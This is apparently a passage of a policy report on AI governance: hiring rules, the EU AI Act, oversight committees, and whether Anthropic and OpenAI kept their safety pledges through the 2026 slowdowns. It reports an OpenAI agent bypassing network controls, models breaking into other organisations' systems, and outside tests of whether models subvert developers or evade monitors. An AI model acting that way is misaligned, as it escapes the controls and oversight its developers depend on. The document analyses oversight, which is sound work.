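M-25-21 was still in force on 27 August 2026, when the government's personnel office applied it to hiring. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports the office's advice that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category. MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring* adds the condition that the deciding official must review the applicant's record independently. If officials simply ratify the AI's output,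 the use becomes high-impact. An agency's use could therefore become high-impact with no change to the software, as busy officials read fewer and fewer records, and the agency would have to sample their work to find out.

### Europe's duty to suspend use

Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to monitor them according to the supplier's instructions. If an organisation has reason to think that a system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities without undue delay. Catapang (2026), in *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future*, gives medical AI and recruitment tools as examples of high-risk systems.

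Unlike the American deadline, which depended on missing precautions, Article 26 depends on evidence of danger. It does not specify an error rate, so a hospital still needs to set its own threshold. A written threshold would also make it difficult for the hospital to claim later that it had no reason for concern.

The duty has not yet begun. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and the later one to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as many medical devices.

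### Keeping watch after approval

A committee that stops checking a tool after approving it will not notice when the tool gets worse. Lanzolla and colleagues recommend "adaptive governance", in which a company keeps revising its controls as it learns from use. A specific person reviews incidents and near misses, and must use the lessons to set new thresholds or strengthen controls.

They describe a global bank whose AI use-case committee rates each tool's risk as high, medium or low. The committee then records which checks the tool needs, how often staff must review it after launch, and who may approve changes. The bank built these requirements into its credit-approval software, so managers cannot skip a check, and both the business and the risk department must agree to any exception. No comparable control stopped Microsoft from testing GPT-4 in India without its joint board's approval.

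The evidence for adaptive governance is thin. Between 2022 and 2025, Lanzolla and colleagues interviewed senior staff at seven organisations, including Microsoft, Nasdaq and several banks, and compared the interviews with public documents from more than 40 other financial institutions. This is a good way to learn how committees are supposed to work and what problems they face, but it cannot show that companies with such committees have fewer harmful errors, because the study did not compare outcomes and many interviewees were responsible for the systems they described. Banks also have long experience of independent model checks, so a hospital might find the same arrangements harder to run.

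Catapang proposes automating more of this process by using measurable conditions to determine whether a model moves forward or returns to an earlier version. An organisation using a supplier's model could adopt the conditions for deployment and monitoring, but not those for data collection and training, which the supplier controls. Catapang specifies in advance how to judge whether the scheme works, but nobody has tested it yet.

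Councils can also stop meeting. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Working Council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, that they had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. The office that ran the council had filled three of its ten posts. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) recommended defining the council's duties and how often it must meet.

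The GAO also surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon. Six said that sharing resources and good practice would help them apply the department's principles for responsible AI. Officials from four described problems that arose while the council was not meeting and that closer cooperation might have eased. These are opinions, and they do not establish that the lack of meetings caused any AI system to fail.

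A single organisation may also see too few failures to learn from. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (Verma and Williams, 2025) proposes a shared body to track how the nuclear industry uses AI. Engineers already apply AI to reactor design and maintenance planning, and are studying reactors that would run with few or no human operators. Many of these uses are poorly documented. Verma and Williams worry about decisions whose effects appear much later. At Fukushima, for example, engineers had settled the height of the seawall and the position of the emergency generators before construction began.

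The observatory would survey researchers, plant staff, regulators and students around the world each year, interview some of them, and publish the results. It would also hold workshops where AI specialists, nuclear specialists and members of the public discuss risks and draw up norms. Companies often keep their uses of AI secret, so Verma and Williams suggest a confidential review board that could report general trends without identifying anyone.

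The observatory could tell one plant about a problem at another and notice a slow loss of skill that no single plant would think worth reporting. It would be too slow to catch a faulty software update, because a year can pass between surveys. Participation would be voluntary, and the plants with the most to hide would be the least likely to reply. The observatory would have no power to stop anything, but a regulator could remedy this by requiring each plant to respond in writing to a serious finding within a fixed time. The observatory still seems to be only a proposal.

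### Whether committees slow down useful tools

Delaying approval of a tool can do harm. In the hospital example, nurses without the tool miss ten more patients a month than the tool does, so a committee that takes three months to approve it leaves about 30 patients without a timely warning. Committees rarely have to account for this harm, because nobody complains about an alert that the hospital had not yet switched on.

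Most of the remedies match the scrutiny to the risk. The bank's committee demands fewer checks for low-risk tools. M-25-21 lets agencies use existing bodies as their boards, exempts small pilots under certain conditions, and encourages a single streamlined approval for closely related uses. A hospital can also hold its committee to a deadline, after which the medical director must decide.

Committees do not seem to be the main obstacle to AI adoption in the American government. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* attributes slow adoption to staff shortages, a risk-averse culture, problems with procurement and funding, and low public trust. An overcautious committee could be part of a risk-averse culture, but abolishing it would leave the other causes in place. Agencies also disclosed nearly 70 per cent more uses of AI in 2025, the year Vought issued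 M-25-21, though some of the increase came from NASA reporting research projects it had previously left out. The Pentagon officials who had difficulties while their council was not meeting wanted more coordination, which suggests that a council can speed up work as well as delay it.

### When nobody answers the alerts

People who receive too many alerts stop responding to them. At Nasdaq, an AI system that looks for market manipulation can produce hundreds of alerts a second, and Lanzolla and colleagues report that surges can overwhelm the staff who investigate them. At one bank, the fraud model's predictions were sound, but alerts went to the wrong team, or no team was clearly responsible for the next step. Customer-service staff sometimes contacted clients about alerts that fraud analysts had not yet checked. The bank mapped each step, gave analysts clear authority to close weak alerts,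 and set rules for when to suppress, investigate or pass on an alert. Lanzolla and colleagues say this reduced delays and overload.

A tool that issues fewer alerts can help more patients even if it detects fewer cases. Suppose the hospital could raise the alert level so that the tool issues 200 alerts a month instead of 400 and flags 75 deteriorating patients instead of 80. If nurses answer 60 per cent of alerts at the old level and 90 per cent at the new one, the change increases the number of patients they reach from 48 to about 68. The old level is better only if nurses answer more than about 84 per cent of its alerts, which is why the trigger in the table is 85 per cent. The calculation assumes that nurses are as likely to ignore a real emergency as a false alarm. Experienced nurses may do better, so the hospital should check which alerts they ignore before it raises the level.

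A committee can overlook a warning as easily as a nurse can. The hospital's tripwire reduces that risk because the head of nursing must resume manual scoring without waiting for a meeting. The hospital could also have its staffing system schedule the extra work automatically if nobody responds to the trigger within a day.

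## Whether the commitments hold when they become costly

A hospital can discipline a head of nursing who refuses to bring back manual scoring, but an AI developer can rewrite its own tripwire, usually before anyone outside the company can object. The last of the five premises behind deciding in advance is that the organisation will keep its promise. Whether it holds depends on how companies behave when keeping a promise goes against their interests.

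The clearest test would come if a company's model crossed a written threshold while its safeguards were plainly inadequate, so that the company had to stop or break its commitment. No developer appears to have announced that it was in that position. The available evidence is less direct, and consists of commitments that companies changed before they were triggered and slowdowns with several causes.

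### Two early tests at Anthropic

In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned Dario Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company was about to release, might help people make biological weapons. Competitors were preparing their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays reporting by Bloomberg, says he told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it. The company followed its policy under pressure, though the delay was only a few days.

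Anthropic withdrew another commitment shortly before it came due. In 2023 it had promised to define the fourth of its AI Safety Levels, including the tests that would give warning of it, by the time it reached the third. It released Claude Opus 4 under third-level safeguards in May 2025 without having published those tests, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had defined the capabilities that would call for the fourth level. Its later policy lists the commitment as dropped on 31 March 2025, less than two months before the release, so the release did not break it. Anthropic's explanation for the change, that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels, was reasonable.

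### The pledge to pause, before and after February 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic called its policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund quote this wording and note that version 3.0 removed it. Anthropic now writes of its stricter recommendations for the whole industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

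Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy turned several earlier obligations into recommendations. One was to have security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves from stealing a model's weights. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company also had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 raised that threshold to a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and only recommended a written argument for safety. Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards.

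Anthropic's main reason for the change was that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened. In the same month, Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the old research threshold, which makes the timing look suspicious. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says he had been pressing for it for about a year.

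Karnofsky, speaking for himself and not for Anthropic, argues in defence that the pledge had begun to do harm. He thinks the old policy worked when it set an ambitious target that the company could reach. It got teams across Anthropic to cooperate on resisting jailbreaks, which he doubts they would have done otherwise. But the next targets were out of reach. He sees no way to protect model weights from state-backed thieves within a couple of years without stopping development, possibly for years, or slowing it almost as much. Declaring that a model had crossed the next threshold could therefore have damaged the company extremely badly, and he felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models fell short of it. He does not believe this pressure led anyone to make an unreasonable call.

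Karnofsky doubts that a lone pause would persuade anyone. Anthropic activated its third-level safeguards in 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, and after a large trial, it still could not show that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects companies to spend a long time unable to show either. A developer that paused during that time might look alarmist, and its competitors would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit.

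His account of the pressure is the most persuasive part of the defence, because it is awkward for an insider to admit. But the problem he describes remains, since Anthropic's own staff still judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, and some promises still depend on their answer. Milder consequences should make staff less reluctant to report a crossing, but they also oblige the company to do less about it.

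### Mixed reviews, and the critics

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to approve of it cautiously. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that nobody will keep. They value the new Risk Reports because these cover models used internally and explain why the company decided to go ahead. But Anthropic still sets its own goals and assesses its own progress, and they think it could have made more unconditional promises with little sacrifice, such as minimum staffing for safety work.

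They worry most about what happens when the risk is too high. A company that released a model in breach of a pledge to pause would face public anger and perhaps regulators. A company that admitted in a report that the risk was unacceptable and then justified the release would probably attract much less attention. They also fear that other companies will cite Anthropic's example to weaken their own promises without publishing more in return.

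Critics object mainly that Anthropic let people believe it had bound itself. Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for that impression. If it can withdraw its central promise because keeping it might prove too burdensome, people have less reason to rely on the promises that replaced it. Trust in Anthropic had fallen further by November 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had declared it not a safe AI laboratory. Some of the researchers were objecting to its progress towards AI that builds its own successors, so the withdrawn pledge cannot fully explain the loss of trust.

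No published count seems to support the broader claim that nine of the twelve companies with safety frameworks have moved their thresholds. Williams and Freund give the figure of twelve, but they do not say how many of those companies changed a threshold. Even an accurate count would mix changes that tightened a policy with changes that loosened it. In October 2024, for instance, Anthropic tightened its policy by adding a threshold for AI research. In the same update, it stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a reason for stronger safeguards, and made it a reason for more tests. A useful count would record the direction of each change and whether any model was close to the threshold at the time.

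### Clauses about competitors

The first version of Anthropic's pledge, from 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version broadened this exception, allowing the company to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. If Anthropic lowered them, it would have to put significant effort into persuading the American government to regulate.

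Before version 3.0, Anthropic started with strict requirements that it could relax if its rivals were careless. It now starts with looser ones and must go further only if its rivals are careful or it has a clear lead. It also promises to try hard to match a competitor's better safeguard if the burden would be no greater than it was for the competitor, but it will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

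OpenAI's clause still works in the older direction. OpenAI has to confirm a rival's release before it can relax any safeguards, so they stay in place if it is unsure. Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, so it can continue if it is unsure. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a clause applies. This difference matters most when a company does not know what its rivals are doing, which is normal because developers keep their unreleased models secret.

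A single careless company can make either kind of clause fail. Suppose three developers have safeguards rated 8 out of 10, and a fourth releases an equally dangerous model with safeguards rated 2. Under a clause like OpenAI's, each of the three could lower its safeguards to just above 2 if it judged that this added little to the overall risk. That judgement is easier to defend when a dangerous model is already available. Under a clause like Anthropic's, the three would no longer have to match one another, because not every competitor is careful.

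The justification for clauses about competitors is that guarding one model does little good when criminals can use another. This makes sense for misuse by outsiders, but it is a poor reason to relax controls on a model that might misbehave inside the company that trained it, because a rival's carelessness does not make that model safer to run. The clauses would be easier to defend if they covered only misuse by outsiders.

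### The slowdowns of 2026

Both companies slowed down in 2026, at some cost. In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical cyber level. It paused some training, partly because of the break-in at Hugging Face. In September it stopped training and testing its most capable models for eleven days after an agent bypassed network controls. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in internal tests.

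Anthropic imposed two separate restrictions, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It paused the general release of new frontier models because the classifiers that block misuse were, in Amodei's words, "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). It also limited its employees' use of one model while it improved its monitoring.

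Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said the delay was not prompted by an incident or by any credible concern that one had occurred. As part of its security work, the company has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, having already found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Even if Amodei is right that no particular incident prompted the delay, these disclosures made it easier to justify.

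| Slowdown | What the company held back | Probable main cause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements | Written threshold |
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and its largest training run for longer | Written threshold and incident |
| OpenAI, September | Training and testing of its most capable models | Incident |
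| OpenAI, from September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Executive discretion after a bad test result, as far as anyone has said |
| Anthropic, by November | General release of new models, and full internal use of one | Executive discretion, guided by a standard for safeguards |
| Anthropic, November to January | Training of its next model | Executive discretion |

Only the restrictions on Astra were clearly caused mainly by a written threshold. This case still matters, because Karnofsky wrote in February that he did not expect any leading developer to slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. Six months later OpenAI did slow down, partly because of such a policy, although the two-week slowdown may have been too short to prove him wrong.

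OpenAI's leaders had to decide for themselves to halt in September, because no written threshold specifically covered an agent slipping out of its training environment. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists "long-range autonomy" and "undermining safeguards" among its research categories. These are dangers that the company was studying but that did not yet meet its criteria for tracking, so they had no High or Critical level.

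The two Anthropic delays suggest that executives will sometimes be careful when no published rule forces them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also explains why he thinks such care can spread. He asks each new recruit to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices attracted them, and says that rivals then take an interest in those practices. This is his own account of his strategy, but it has some outside support, since Sam Altman promised to admit independent evaluators after Anthropic had done so.

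Discretion can also allow a company to keep going. In the same essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A successor might require stronger evidence before stopping, or shareholders might press for speed. Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November, raising $81 billion, and announced the training delay eleven days later. Its shares then rose by about 7 per cent. Investors evidently did not punish the delay, but one morning's trading is weak evidence of how they would react to a year-long pause, and rumours of a code-breaking breakthrough had circulated over the weekend.

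The losses from these decisions have been moderate so far. Amodei says the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, with Chinese models six to twelve months behind. If a company leads by three months, a six-week delay uses up half of its lead. That is a substantial loss, but Karnofsky believed that keeping the old pledge might require a pause of years, and no company has shown what it would do if faced with one. Anews reports that OpenAI already treats the setback from its much shorter halt as an argument for common standards, and InfoCom adds that the company had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories were being as careful.

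### Laws that hold companies to their own frameworks

California's SB 53, a transparency act signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. In Europe, a code of practice explains how developers of general-purpose models can meet the AI Act's safety requirements, and calls for regular safety and security reports. These rules address the simplest way to break a promise, which is to publish a framework and then ignore it.

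They do much less about a company that changes the framework first. The year after Newsom signed SB 53, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause. It also says it addresses the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents. California may therefore be unable to enforce a promise in the company's better-known policy.

According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), SB 53 requires developers to report only incidents that involve deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe, which the law defines by measures such as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers could therefore be exempt from reporting that a model broke into another company's computers if nobody was hurt. KTVU reports that Google disclosed such break-ins in September, four months after they happened and only after the Wall Street Journal had asked about them.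 They would probably have become public sooner if the reporting threshold had been lower.

Lawfare, a legal publication, notes that New York's law uses the same $500 million revenue threshold as California's. The threshold spares small companies, though start-ups say they still bear the burden. But a small company that catches up quickly could build a dangerous model before the strictest duties apply to it, and if it is careless, it could trigger its rivals' competitor clauses.

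### California's proposed shutdown power

In 2024 Newsom vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, that would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. After the incidents of summer 2026 he asked state agencies to reconsider both ideas, and their recommendations appeared in November. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state, not the companies, would set baseline safety standards. This is the most direct answer to the problem of companies rewriting their promises, because a company cannot amend a state standard.

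State officials could order a developer to shut down a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of it. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the order would take effect at once, and the developer could then ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, withdraw the order once the danger had passed, and investigate what had gone wrong.

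The AI kill switch that Newsom is promoting is in effect a government-operated tripwire. It covers a weakness in every company policy, which is that the people who decide whether to stop would lose money by stopping. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* says that the power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system themselves. The power would probably have made no difference in September, when OpenAI halted its own training.

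The power would not apply to a company that weakened its safeguards without causing an immediate emergency. Officials would also have to learn of the danger in time. The recommendations would shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, a large improvement but still too slow for an agent that does its damage within a few hours. A developer also cannot switch off copies of a model that were stolen or that people downloaded after it was published. The proposal will have no legal force unless the legislature passes it.

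Amodei wants federal law to go further and let regulators block training as well as release. He prefers this to a cap on computing power because it would give companies a reason to build better safeguards so that they could resume. He also suggests making developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a much more powerful model to help build the next one, compared with Anthropic's own wait of 14 days. The difference is a fair indication of how much longer a company thinks it can wait when its competitors have to wait too.

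### Assessors inside OpenAI

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has kept a promise. On 16 November, OpenAI agreed to admit staff from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that these staff can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished models, depending on their task. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

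Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to test several claims that OpenAI has so far judged for itself, including that its models have not tried to subvert their developers' intentions during internal use, and that monitors would notice the reasoning behind such an attempt. Under the terms quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, which would embarrass OpenAI.

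This is considerably more than outsiders had before, but less than the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. NPR, the American public broadcaster, reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. This rule is likely to deter employees who want to report a problem quietly, such as a manager skipping a test. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

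The assessors have no power to stop anything and depend on the company's continued goodwill. METR is also one of Anthropic's embedded evaluators, along with SecureBio and Accenture. A METR staff member told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that the laboratories keep working with them. The California recommendations suggest that the state could assign auditors to companies and revoke the licence of any auditor that was not independent enough. With those changes, an auditor would be less likely to lose its next job over a critical report.

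### A public registry of responses

Mengesha has proposed a public registry of if-then responses, in which organisations would record in advance what they will do if a particular event occurs. This would make plans easier to compare. A government might discover, for example, that it is relying on a developer to shut down a stolen model while the developer is relying on the government. Companies could also see which of their rivals had made the same promise. Anthropic's competitor clauses require this information, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack it.

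A registry that kept every dated version would also expose quiet withdrawals. With such a registry, anyone could have seen in April 2025 that Anthropic had dropped its promise to define the fourth safety level, without comparing old policy documents. But publicity alone would not oblige a company to act on its entry, and the companies least willing to act could write something vague or stay out.

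A legislature could strengthen the registry by requiring notice before a company weakens an entry. If Anthropic had needed to give 90 days' notice on 31 March 2025, its original promise would have remained in force until 29 June. The company would have had to define the fourth level before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May, postpone the release, or break the promise in public.
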